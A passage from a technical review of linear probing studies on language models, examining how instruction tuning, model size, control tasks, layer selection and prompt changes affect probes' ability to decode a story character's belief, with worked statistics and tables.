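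Models with a public checkpoint after every training stage allow a cleaner comparison, and other researchers have probed them for information other than characters' beliefs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed OLMo-2-7B at four checkpoints: the base model, then SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check (RLVR). The probes decoded a state that the prompt had set up and that the model later had to recall. Their accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at the SFT stage and then levelled off. The model's recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

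On this evidence, SFT accounts for nearly all the improvement over the base model, and DPO and RLVR add almost nothing, though at 95.3% the probe had little room left to improve. The paper also warns that comparing released checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of any one training objective or establish which stage formed the representation. The probe already scored 78.7% on the base model, which suggests that much of the representation formed during pretraining.

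Probe directions show a related pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for whether a model is being tested, at several training stages of Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It uses the cosine between two probe directions, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. In both sizes, the probes fitted after SFT, after DPO and on the final reasoning model have cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. So tuning changed this direction little, if at all, after SFT.

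*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It separates the activations of a base model and its tuned version into features that either model might have. SFT produced many features found almost only in the tuned model and suppressed a considerable share of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features and made fewer, milder changes.

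Preference training with a different goal can still change a direction substantially. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to take on historical characters such as Darwin. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, SFT on in-character answers left the truth direction fairly close to the original, with an average cosine of 0.82 over 15 characters (another of their analyses gives about 0.97). A longer procedure, which used DPO to instil a written description of the character and then fine-tuned the model on descriptions of itself in that role, lowered the average to 0.40. Because this procedure combines DPO with further fine-tuning, DPO may not be responsible for all of the difference. None of these studies isolates the effect of RLHF or probes a character's beliefs.

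### Why the gain shrinks with size

The Llama-2 gains fall from 20 points to 5 as the models grow, partly because of a ceiling effect. Llama-2-70B scores 87% before tuning, so it could gain at most 13 points, while Llama-2-7B could gain 38. The fall alone is therefore not clear evidence that tuning matters less in large models.

One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the base model's errors tuning removed. With $A$ for the accuracy of the best probe, the share is

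$$r = \frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{base}}}{100 - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Tuning removed 53% of the probe's errors at 7 billion parameters, 40% at 13 billion and 38% at 70 billion. If it had removed 53% in the largest model too, accuracy there would have risen by 6.8 points instead of the measured 5.0, but that 1.8-point difference is well within the noise.

Another way to compare the gains from tuning across model sizes is to convert accuracy into $d'$, the distance between the average probe scores of the true and the false items, measured in standard deviations. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the probe's threshold lies halfway between them, accuracy equals $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike accuracy, $d'$ has no upper limit. Tuning raises $d'$ from about 0.6 to 1.8 in the smallest Llama-2 and from about 2.3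 to 2.8 in the largest. The gain in the largest model is still only about half as big, but when accuracy is near 90%, an error of a few points in accuracy corresponds to a large error in $d'$. The three pairs of models can't show whether tuning helps larger models less or whether their accuracy just has less room to rise.

### What tuning might have changed

Even the clear gain at 7 billion parameters has at least three possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction about the base model.

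| Explanation | What tuning did | What probes of the small base model should find |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Taught the model to register something about Noor that it had not registered before | Little or nothing, even with a non-linear probe |
| A more linear form | Combined two facts, already encoded separately, into one direction | A non-linear probe does about as well as a linear probe on the tuned model |
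| A move to the final token | Made the model carry what it had worked out during the story to the end of the statement | Noor's belief is decodable at the end of the story but not at the end of the statement |

The idea of a move to the final token comes from the different tasks the two models are trained for. At the end of the statement about the milk, a base model has to predict the text that comes next, perhaps a line break or another story, and whether the statement is true for Noor hardly affects that prediction. Tuning trains a model to respond to what it has just read, so an assessment of the statement would be useful at that point. The idea is hard to test with the usual label, because the statement has not yet appeared when the story ends. A probe at the end of the story would have to predict what Noor believes is in the pitcher.

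All three explanations are consistent with the small gain at 70 billion parameters if pretraining at that size had already done what tuning did for the smaller models. The large base model might have registered the missing information, combined the two facts, or carried the result to the final token. The last possibility needs an extra assumption, because predicting what follows the statement is the same task for a base model of any size. A ceiling effect would also shrink the gain under any of the explanations. The shrinking gap is therefore not enough to choose between them.

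Three experiments that Bortoletto and colleagues did not run would help: testing non-linear probes on the base models, testing probes at other tokens, and applying probes trained on a base model to its tuned version. Zhu and colleagues tried non-linear classifiers, but only on tuned models.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports the third kind of experiment for another property, the authorship of a text, in six families of models. A probe trained on the base model performed almost as well on the final tuned version at the tokens of the text itself. Averaged over models, the loss was at most 0.15 in $d'$ at every depth, and 94% of individual comparisons showed a loss of 0.10 or less. At the position where the model forms its answer, however, probes trained and tested on the same version of the model did worse on at least one set of texts after tuning in four of the six families.

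Tuning left authorship information where it was in the text and, in several model families, made it harder to decode at the final token. Belief behaved differently in Llama-2, where tuning raised the score at the final token. The authorship result is evidence against a general rule that tuning moves information to the last position. It doesn't rule out such a move for beliefs, because a chat model may have more use for a judgement about a statement than for one about who wrote a text.

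The evaluation-awareness probes best fit the idea that tuning reshapes a direction the base model already has. The base model's direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the tuned directions at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, while two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* interprets this as tuning stabilising the existing direction. The higher cosine at 32 billion would be consistent with tuning having a smaller effect on larger models, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

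Studies of models' internal mechanisms give more support for reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several, including one in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking objects and one in which DPO bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it. Models' answers also hint at reuse. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% on questions about beliefs about beliefs before instruction tuning and 94% after, although the base model could also reach the maximum score when the prompt laid out the steps. However, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found some features only in models after SFT, which shows that SFT can add to what a model represents, but not that it adds anything about beliefs.

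### Tuning a model to hold Bayesian beliefs

The clearest case of tuning creating a decodable belief is in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that act as a travel assistant for a user over five rounds. In each round the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then sees which one the user prefers. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the assistant has to infer these weights from the user's choices.

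An ideal assistant would do this with Bayes' rule. It starts from a probability for every possible set of weights $\theta$ and updates it after each round $i$:

$$P(\theta \mid D_{\le i}) \propto P(c_i \mid O_i, \theta)\; P(\theta \mid D_{\le i-1})$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of three flights, $c_i$ is the user's choice and $D_{\le i}$ is everything seen up to that round. The last factor is the *prior*, the belief before the new choice. The middle factor is the *likelihood*, the probability of that choice given the weights. The result is the *posterior*, the updated belief.

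The main comparison uses three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2: the original model, one fine-tuned on the flights users actually chose, and one fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong but reflect what one could know at the time. The researchers fitted linear probes to predict the ideal assistant's beliefs from each model's activations. The table gives each model's score at its best layer. For the prior and the posterior, the score is a divergence from the ideal belief, so zero is a perfect match.

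| Measure | Starting model | Tuned on users' choices | Tuned on the ideal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (divergence) | no signal | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Posterior (divergence) | no signal | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Size of the update, standing in for the likelihood (correlation) | no signal | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Recommendations that match the ideal assistant's | near chance (33%) | 69% | 84% |

In both tuned models, the three quantities become decodable from layers 15 to 25 onwards. The researchers probed three token positions, including the end of the input, and found nothing comparable in the starting model. So fine-tuning can make a belief linearly decodable without any preference training. Both tuned models started from the same parameters and were trained on the same task, so the difference between them comes from the training signal alone. This makes the use of a single SFT dataset in the Pythia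 comparison a more serious limitation, since different examples could have produced a quite different gain.

The belief, however, is the assistant's own estimate of what a user wants, not a story character's belief about the world, and nobody in the task believes something false because they missed an event. A probe for it doesn't need to separate what one agent believes from what another knows, which is the hard part of the protagonist label. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tuned their models on the task they probed, whereas Meta tuned Llama-2 as a general chat assistant. The study shows what tuning can do, but not what it did to Llama-2's handling of Noor.

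It also shows that a tuned model may make little use of a belief that a probe can decode. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the encoded prior with a different one, the model tuned on the ideal assistant mostly changed its recommendations as Bayes' rule would require. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, was 77%. The model tuned on users' choices reached 52%, close to chance, although a probe could read the belief from its activations too. Feeding the beliefs decoded from this second model into the ideal assistant's explicit calculation raised the match with the ideal recommendations from 69% to 78%, so the model encoded more information than it used.

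## Checks on whether the gains lie in the model or in the probe

A probe on Llama-2-70B gets 8,192 numbers per item and a choice of 80 layers, while one on Pythia-70M gets 512 numbers and 6 layers. Probe accuracy could therefore rise with model size even if larger models represented characters' beliefs no better. Tuning changes neither the width nor the number of layers, so this problem mainly affects the size trend. Overfitting and small test sets can distort both the size and tuning trends.

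Bortoletto and colleagues ran two checks, one with randomly permuted labels and one with shortened activation vectors.

### When a probe can memorise its items

A linear probe fits its labels perfectly if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ give every item $i$ a chosen score $t_i$, positive for True and negative for False:

$$W a_i + b = t_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

To give $N$ items chosen scores, a linear probe on activations of width $d$ must satisfy $N$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns (its weights and a bias). If $N$ is at most $d+1$, and no activation is an exact weighted average of others (negative weights included), a solution exists for any scores, so the probe can fit any labels, including meaningless ones. With somewhat more items it can still fit most random labellings, and at $N = 2(d+1)$ it can fit half of them.

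| Input to the probe | Numbers per item | Fits any labels up to | Fits half of all random labellings at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 513 items | 1,026 items |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 2,049 items | 4,098 items |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 4,097 items | 8,194 items |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 8,193 items | 16,386 items |
| Any model, shortened to 100 numbers | 100 | 101 items | 202 items |

BigToM supplies at most 800 probing items, and Zhu and colleagues probably used about half of them. They drew these from stories outside the benchmark's test set. In their appendix, they report changed answers out of 100 false-belief stories, which suggests that the test set had 100 stories and left another 100, or 400 items, for probing. If they held out a fifth of those items, or 80, the standard deviation of a 78.3% accuracy across splits would be $\sqrt{0.783 \times 0.217 / 80}$, or 4.6 points. Their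 published interval implies the same spread.

With 1,026 items, a probe on Pythia-70M fails to fit half of all random labellings. Even 800 items is well below that number, so a probe can memorise its fitting items in every model compared, including the smallest. Memorisation therefore doesn't require the extra width of the larger models, and accuracy on the fitting items gives no evidence about any of the models.

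### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads the activation for a word and assigns the word to one of 45 grammatical categories. The *control task* uses the same words and categories, but gives each distinct word a random category that it keeps wherever it occurs. Grammatical information in the activations doesn't help with this task, but a probe that recognises a word and has memorised its category can answer correctly in a new sentence.

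*Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These are their results for its first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
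|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small advantage may come from memorising. The linear probe also memorises a lot. Restricting its weights to rank 10 barely lowers its accuracy on the real task and raises selectivity by 7 points. Restricting rank can't help a belief probe, because its single row of weights already has rank 1.

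Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probing method based on prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. If an activation identifies a word very clearly, the word's random label is easy to learn, so a high control score can partly reflect the activations.

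### Randomly permuted labels

Bortoletto and colleagues made their control by randomly permuting the belief labels across items. Probes fitted to the permuted labels scored at chance, both on the full activations and on vectors shortened to 1,000 and 100 numbers. This looks like high selectivity, but the same control would give chance for any probe. Let $y$ be the permuted label of a held-out item and $\hat{y}$ the probe's answer. The label is effectively a coin toss that has nothing to do with the item or with the fitting data, so

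$$P(\hat{y} = y) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{y} = \text{True}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{y} = \text{False}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With permuted labels, a probe averages 50% on test items whether it has one weight or a million. Memorising the fitting items doesn't help, because no permuted label can be worked out from the others. It does help in Hewitt and Liang's control, because the same words reappear in the test set with the same labels. They themselves contrast their control with earlier experiments, which gave every example its own random label to show that neural networks can fit pure noise.

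With permuted labels, selectivity is accuracy minus 50. It is about 37 points for Llama-2-70B and 12 for Llama-2-7B, the same 25-point gap as in accuracy. The control can therefore reveal errors in the procedure, such as held-out labels leaking into the fitting, but it can't show whether probe capacity contributes to the size trend. Bortoletto and colleagues judged Pythia's overall accuracy too low for a selectivity comparison, so this check is missing for the family with the most sizes.

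The two kinds of control are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which fits both. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both a structured control and a shuffled one. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into the model's computation. States from early in the reasoning work more often. The structured control gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can solve it by recognising the position. The shuffled control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate, so a probe that beats the control must be using something besides position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper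 focuses on beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A structured control for BigToM could give each story one random label, shared by its four items. If items from the same story were in both the training and test sets, a probe could identify the story and repeat its label, and the control score would measure how much easier this gets as models grow. Splitting the data by whole stories would remove this overlap and return the control score to chance.

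Recognising stories can't raise the real protagonist score, because every story has two True items and two False ones. So memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the size trend, even though the permuted labels don't rule it out.

### Shortened activation vectors

The other check directly limits the number of inputs to the probe. *Principal components* are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, in descending order. Bortoletto and colleagues projected the activations onto the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 components and fitted new probes to these shorter vectors. A probe on 100 components has 101 adjustable numbers whether the model is 512 or 8,192 wide, so it can't memorise several hundred items with arbitrary labels.

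The 1,000-component setting is a much weaker test. If the probing set has 800 items, their activations vary along at most 799 directions, so keeping 1,000 components discards nothing.

In all the models, Bortoletto and colleagues could generally recover most of the original accuracy with less than a tenth of the inputs. Of the four settings, this corresponds to 100 components for every model except Pythia-70M, for which it is 10. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of memorisation. This check is more informative than the one with permuted labels, because a probe that relied on thousands of weights would have lost accuracy.

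It is less clear whether the size and tuning trends hold at a fixed number of components. Bortoletto and colleagues published these accuracies as plots and reported size curves only for the full activations. If "most" means more than half of each model's margin above 50%, Llama-2-70B would still score above 68.5%, compared with 62% for the full-width probe on Llama-2-7B. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model would still score above 66%. The largest differences would probably remain, unless the smaller or untuned model did better on the shorter vectors. The 5-point gain from tuning at 70 billion parameters could easily disappear.

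Using the same number of components for every model doesn't make the comparison completely fair either. The top 100 may capture more of the variation in one model than in another, and they could miss a belief direction along which the activations vary little.

### Scores below chance in the early layers

The results with permuted labels also help to explain why protagonist scores fall below 50% in the early layers. Bortoletto and colleagues suspect that the probes overfit to spurious features in those layers. Ordinary overfitting should also have affected the probes fitted to permuted labels, but those stayed at chance. The low scores must therefore depend on how the real labels are arranged, as when a probe memorises three corners of Noor's square and gets the fourth wrong.

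Bortoletto and colleagues expect that choosing a separate stopping point for each probe would flatten the dip. Stopping each probe separately could also change the size trend, because Pythia-70M's best score would probably rise from about 20% to about 50%. Overfitting may lower scores in the middle layers, by amounts that could differ between models.

A stronger penalty on large weights is another option. Hewitt and Liang found that the right penalty could make probes more selective, while stopping training early made little difference in part-of-speech tagging. Bortoletto and colleagues used one fairly light penalty for all models. The same penalty restricts a probe less when the activations have larger values, so it may not have been equally strict before and after tuning.

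Raising every score below 50% to 50%, as the code of Zhu and colleagues did, hides these signs of a fault in the fitting or the split. It can also create a slight bias. With 80 test items, a probe at chance has a standard error of 5.6 points. If the code replaced low scores before averaging over many splits, the average for a head with no signal would be

$$50 + \frac{5.6}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 52.2$$

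A map of hundreds of heads would then show a faint signal everywhere.

### The best of many layers

Bortoletto and colleagues represented each model by its best layer, which favours models with more layers. Suppose that no layer carries any signal, so each score is 50% plus random error. The expected best score among $n$ layers is

$$E[\text{best}] = 50 + \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times m_n$$

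Here SE is the standard error of one score, $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two layers, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. This maximum is 1.27 for 6 layers and 2.43 for 80.

The standard error depends on the size of the test set, which Bortoletto and colleagues don't give. The table uses an estimate of 80 items, based on Zhu and colleagues' interval, which gives a standard error of 5.6 points at chance. Layer scores are correlated because each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives, and because all the probes for one model are tested on the same items. The correlation of 0.75 is only illustrative, since neighbouring layers would be more strongly correlated than distant ones.

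| Base model | Layers | Expected best score with no signal, independent layers | Expected best score with no signal, correlation 0.75 | Estimated actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 57.1% | 53.5% | about 20% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 61.8% | 55.9% | about 60% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 61.6% | 55.8% | about 62% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 62.1% | 56.0% | about 72% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 63.6% | 56.8% | about 87% |

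Choosing among 80 layers instead of 6 adds about 6.5 points if the layers are independent and about 3 if they are strongly correlated. Llama-2-70B and Llama-2-7B differ less in depth, so in this calculation the extra layers give the 70B model an advantage of at most 2 points, far too little to explain the 25-point gap.

Pythia-12B's 60% and Llama-2-7B's 62% look much weaker, however, and neither is good evidence that a probe can decode Noor's belief from the model. If the layers were independent, the best layer in each model would score about this well by luck. If the layers were strongly correlated, the two scores would be only 4 to 6 points above what the best layer would score by luck, which is roughly one standard error of a single score. Even with 160 test items, the best of Pythia-12B's layers would score 58% by luck if the layers were independent.

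To test whether the best layer's score exceeds chance, a researcher could permute the labels many times, record the best layer's score each time, and check how often it is at least as high as the score on the real labels. Alternatively, they could choose the layer on one set of stories and measure its accuracy on another.

### How far the averages reach

Zhu and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over 100 random splits, but they selected from a much larger set, the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B. They say their correction for multiple tests covers the ten best heads. If it multiplied each p-value by ten, correcting for all 1,024 heads instead would leave six of the ten significantly above 75%. The best head, at 78.3%, would easily remain significant.

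The interval of 77.4% to 79.2% for that head also has a narrower meaning than it may seem to have. All 100 splits reuse the same stories, so the interval measures how much the average depends on the split. It would shrink towards zero with enough splits, even if the stories were few and unusual. A rough interval for new stories comes from treating the estimated 400 items as independent:

$$78.3 \pm 1.96 \times 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.783 \times 0.217}{400}} \approx 78.3 \pm 4.0$$

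This interval runs from about 74% to 82% and includes 75%, the score a line can reach on the square without a direction for the protagonist's belief. Items from the same story aren't independent, so the true interval could be wider. Mistral's best head clearly carries some information about Noor, but it is less certain that the head represents her belief linearly.

Refitting the probes with several seeds for the 12 models that Bortoletto and colleagues studied would show how much the scores depend on the data split, but testing whether the scores hold for new stories would require a larger set of them.

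### What text alone or an untrained model could achieve

A probe on a trained model should also do better than a classifier that sees only the text, and neither check by Bortoletto and colleagues tests this. The stories contain simple cues to the labels. In Noor's story, "oat milk" appears three times and "almond milk" once, and the statement with the rarer phrase is true. In another BigToM story, about a marine biologist named Aniket, "healthy" appears twice and "damaged" once, and the coral is damaged. This cue gives the oracle label in some stories, though not all. The protagonist label also depends on whether the character notices the event, and the story's ending contains "not" when the character misses it.

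A text classifier that combines word counts with the word "not" might score well on both labels without tracking the story's events. If it were as accurate as the probes, the probes' accuracy would be consistent with a model that only combines the same two cues.

Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each input token affected an activation's position along the joint belief directions. The tokens with the largest effect described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the world, and whether the character noticed it. This makes it less likely that the probes respond to irrelevant words. But the same tokens include the repeated phrases and the "not", so the result doesn't rule out that the probes rely on these cues.

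The comparison with ToMi, whose stories are short numbered sentences about people moving objects, is better evidence that the result is not specific to BigToM. Across Mistral's heads, joint-probe accuracy on the two datasets correlated at 0.86. But the probe directions were only moderately similar, and a joint probe can succeed using only the two simpler facts.

The other missing baseline is an untrained model, with the same architecture but random parameters. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for part-of-speech tagging scored almost as high on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%) as on the first and second trained layers (97.2% and 96.6%). Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers. Accuracy also differed more when the probe had to find which word in a sentence another word depends on, at 79.9%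 for the untrained network and 89.7% and 84.5% for the trained layers.

Even an untrained transformer moves information between positions, and its non-linear parts combine features at random. Some of these combinations could join "the statement has the rarer phrase" with "the ending contains *not*", which a linear probe needs to decode Noor's belief. A wider model would have more such combinations, so probe accuracy could rise with size even in models that had learned nothing. Measuring this effect requires probing untrained models of each size.

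In the tuning comparison, the base model serves as a baseline with the same architecture. The 20-point gain in Llama-2-7B is therefore less likely to come from the probe than any difference between model sizes, although it still rests on one split and one set of stories.

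## How changes to the prompt alter probe accuracy

The belief scores so far come from one prompt layout, a story followed by the word "Belief:" and a statement. If a model represents Noor's belief, a probe should still decode it after a small change to the layout. Bortoletto and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt in four ways and probing all 12 models again.

### Four versions of the Noor prompt

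| Change | What it does to the Noor prompt | Expected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Puts ten random tokens, such as word fragments, stray symbols and Korean characters, between "Belief:" and the statement | Lower |
| Misleading | Adds an irrelevant statement from another story, "The water valve is closed" | Lower |
| Time specification | Puts "In the end" before the statement | Higher |
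| Initial belief | Adds a sentence to the story, before the swap, saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher |

The time note addresses an ambiguity in the original prompt, which doesn't specify which moment in the story the statement refers to. When Noor sees the swap, "almond milk" is false for her at the start and true at the end. (Bortoletto and colleagues' illustration reverses the endings, with Noor coming to believe the milk is almond milk when she does not see the swap.) The initial-belief sentence is part of BigToM's template, but Zhu and colleagues left it out of their prompts.

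Bortoletto and colleagues describe all four versions as equivalent in meaning to the original, so a robust representation should hardly change between them. This description fits the random tokens best, because the time note and the initial belief both add information, and the misleading version adds a second statement unrelated to the label.

The wording of the statement also varies in Bortoletto and colleagues' paper. An illustration of the task uses the bare statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but the example prompts in the appendix use "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". The bare statement does little to prompt a model to infer Noor's view. With "Noor believes" in front, the whole sentence is true exactly when the protagonist label is True. Bortoletto and colleagues do not compare the two wordings, but the difference could matter as much as any of the four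 changes, since the verb in a prompt, such as "thinks", can also affect models' answers.

### Accuracy under each version

The prompt changes had little effect on the oracle probes. Misleading statements lowered their accuracy to around 95%, and it stayed high under the other changes. The protagonist probes were more sensitive. Stating Noor's initial belief raised their accuracy, while the other three changes, including the time note, generally lowered it. Misleading statements did so in every model. Bortoletto and colleagues published the protagonist results only as curves for each model, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

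The result for misleading statements is weaker evidence of a fragile representation than it seems. In the example prompt, the irrelevant statement comes last, so the probe reads the activation at the end of the sentence about the water valve, while the label still refers to Noor and the milk. The added sentence can't change activations at earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of the milk statement, which the original probe read, is unchanged. The fall in accuracy shows that less information about Noor reaches a token several words later. The oracle probes' 95% accuracy shows that the final token still encodes whether the earlier statement fits the facts.

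Random tokens come before the statement, so they can change the activation that the probe reads. If each item has its own ten tokens, they also add variation unrelated to belief, and the probe may overfit to it. Accuracy on new stories would then fall even if the model represented Noor's belief just as well. Using the same ten tokens in every prompt would remove this variation, and any remaining fall would be better evidence that the model's representation had changed.

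The time note may have failed because the models were not confused about timing. The pitcher's contents change in both endings, but Noor's belief changes only if she sees the swap, so confusion about timing should have affected the oracle label more. The oracle probes could not have come close to 100% accuracy if the models had mixed up the two moments in some items but not others.

The initial-belief sentence can't reveal the answer by itself, because it is the same in all four of a story's items. A probe that only checked whether the statement matched the sentence would output True for oat milk in both endings and be right half the time. A linear probe that also used whether Noor saw the swap would reach 75% at most, as with the square. So the gain probably comes from how the model processes the sentence. For instance, the sentence may help the model associate oat milk with Noor and then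 keep or discard that association, depending on whether she sees the swap.

### The 2024 and 2025 versions of the study

The 2024 workshop paper and the later version, which Bortoletto and colleagues published in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, cover the same four changes and report the same main findings, but the later version describes them in stronger terms. In 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues called the representations "sensitive to prompt variations, even when such variations should be beneficial". In 2025 they put "brittle" in the title and concluded that accuracy falls even for "semantically neutral" prompts and that the mechanisms for taking another agent's perspective are still fragile.

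The 2024 wording fits the time note, one of the two changes expected to help, but not the other, the initial-belief sentence. The 2025 wording fits the random tokens, provided that accuracy didn't fall because the probe was harder to fit. It describes the misleading statement poorly, because that change moves the final token away from the statement that the label refers to.

### Refitted and transferred probes

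After changing a prompt, a researcher can either test the existing probe on the new activations (*transfer*) or fit a new probe to them. If both probes lose accuracy, less of the information is linearly available, but if only the existing probe does, the information may still be there along another direction.

Bortoletto and colleagues write that they repeated the probing experiments for each prompt, which suggests that they fitted new probes, though they don't say so explicitly. Their code could show whether they did, but in August 2025 the paper's repository was still marked "Under construction".

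Two results also suggest that the probes were refitted for each changed prompt. First, stating the initial belief raised accuracy, whereas a probe transferred to a new context would more often lose accuracy. Second, the oracle probes scored around 95% with misleading statements, although the activation came from the end of an unrelated sentence, where a probe fitted at the end of the relevant statement would be unlikely to do so well.

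The made-up Noor activations illustrate the difference between transfer and refitting. The original protagonist probe had weights (0.5, 2) and a constant of −0.1. Suppose that one new prompt reverses the order of the two numbers in each activation, and that under another the second number encodes only whether Noor saw the swap.

| Item | Label for Noor | Original prompt | Numbers trade places | Second number encodes only seeing |
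|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap, almond milk | True | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.2) | (1.2, 1) |
| Sees the swap, oat milk | False | (−0.8, −1.1) | (−1.1, −0.8) | (−0.8, 1) |
| Does not see the swap, almond milk | False | (0.9, −1.0) | (−1.0, 0.9) | (0.9, −1) |
| Does not see the swap, oat milk | True | (−1.1, 0.8) | (0.8, −1.1) | (−1.1, −1) |
| Correct with the original probe | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
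| Correct with the best new linear probe | | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

When the numbers trade places, the original probe gives the unseen swap with almond milk a score $z$ of 0.5 × (−1.0) + 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.2 and wrongly outputs True, so its outputs now match the oracle's answers. A new probe with weights (2, 0.5) classifies all four items correctly, so no information has been lost. When the second number encodes only seeing, the original probe is equally inaccurate, but no linear probe can classify all four items correctly. The original probe's accuracy therefore can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

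With $A_{i \to j}$ for the accuracy of a probe fitted on prompt $i$ and tested on prompt $j$, and with $o$ and $n$ for the original and new prompts, the total fall splits into two parts:

$$A_{o \to o} - A_{o \to n} = \underbrace{(A_{o \to o} - A_{n \to n})}_{\text{less linear information}} + \underbrace{(A_{n \to n} - A_{o \to n})}_{\text{probe no longer fits}}$$

In the example where the numbers trade places, the whole 50-point drop counts as "probe no longer fits". If Bortoletto and colleagues refitted their probes, they measured only "less linear information", so their results don't show whether the direction moved. Overfitting could also account for some of what they measured. Refitted oracle probes could each have used a different direction and still scored near 100%, so their stable accuracy doesn't establish that each model has one oracle direction that works for every prompt.

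### Whether size or tuning reduces the sensitivity

Bortoletto and colleagues report that misleading statements in the prompt lowered probe accuracy in every model, so neither size nor tuning removed this effect. They compare the result with an earlier finding that instruction-tuned models' answers are more robust to changed prompts but still sensitive to misleading ones. Their results don't establish whether the effect is smaller in larger or tuned models.

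The models are hard to compare because they start from very different scores. The best protagonist probes on the smaller Pythia models are at or below chance, so a further fall can't mean a loss of information about Noor. For models above chance, the comparison depends on how one measures a fall. The table applies a hypothetical fall of 10 points to the estimated best scores of four Llama-2 models. It gives the share of each model's margin above 50% that would remain, and the fall in $d'$, the separation between the probe's scores for true and false items.

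| Model | Original prompt | After a 10-point fall | Margin above chance that remains | Fall in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 52% | 17% | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 82% | 72% | 69% | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-70B | 87% | 77% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 92% | 82% | 76% | 0.98 |

The larger and tuned models would be more robust when measured by the margin that remains and less robust when measured by $d'$, while all four models would be equally sensitive in percentage points. A claim that size or tuning protects against prompt changes would have to hold on more than one of these scales.

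Noise also makes it hard to compare how far two models' accuracy falls, because the comparison involves four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 4.6 points, the comparison has a standard error of 9.2 points, and one model's accuracy would have to fall about 18 points more than the other's for the difference to stand out clearly.

The same experiments could also help explain why tuning raises protagonist accuracy, because the initial-belief sentence adds a cue without changing the model's parameters. If the sentence raised the base Llama-2-7B's accuracy from about 62% to near the tuned model's 82%, the base model could probably already track Noor's belief and just needed a clearer prompt. If the base model stayed far behind, tuning probably adds something that the cue cannot. Comparing the best scores of base and tuned models under both prompts would test this.

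### Probe directions under new wording and formats

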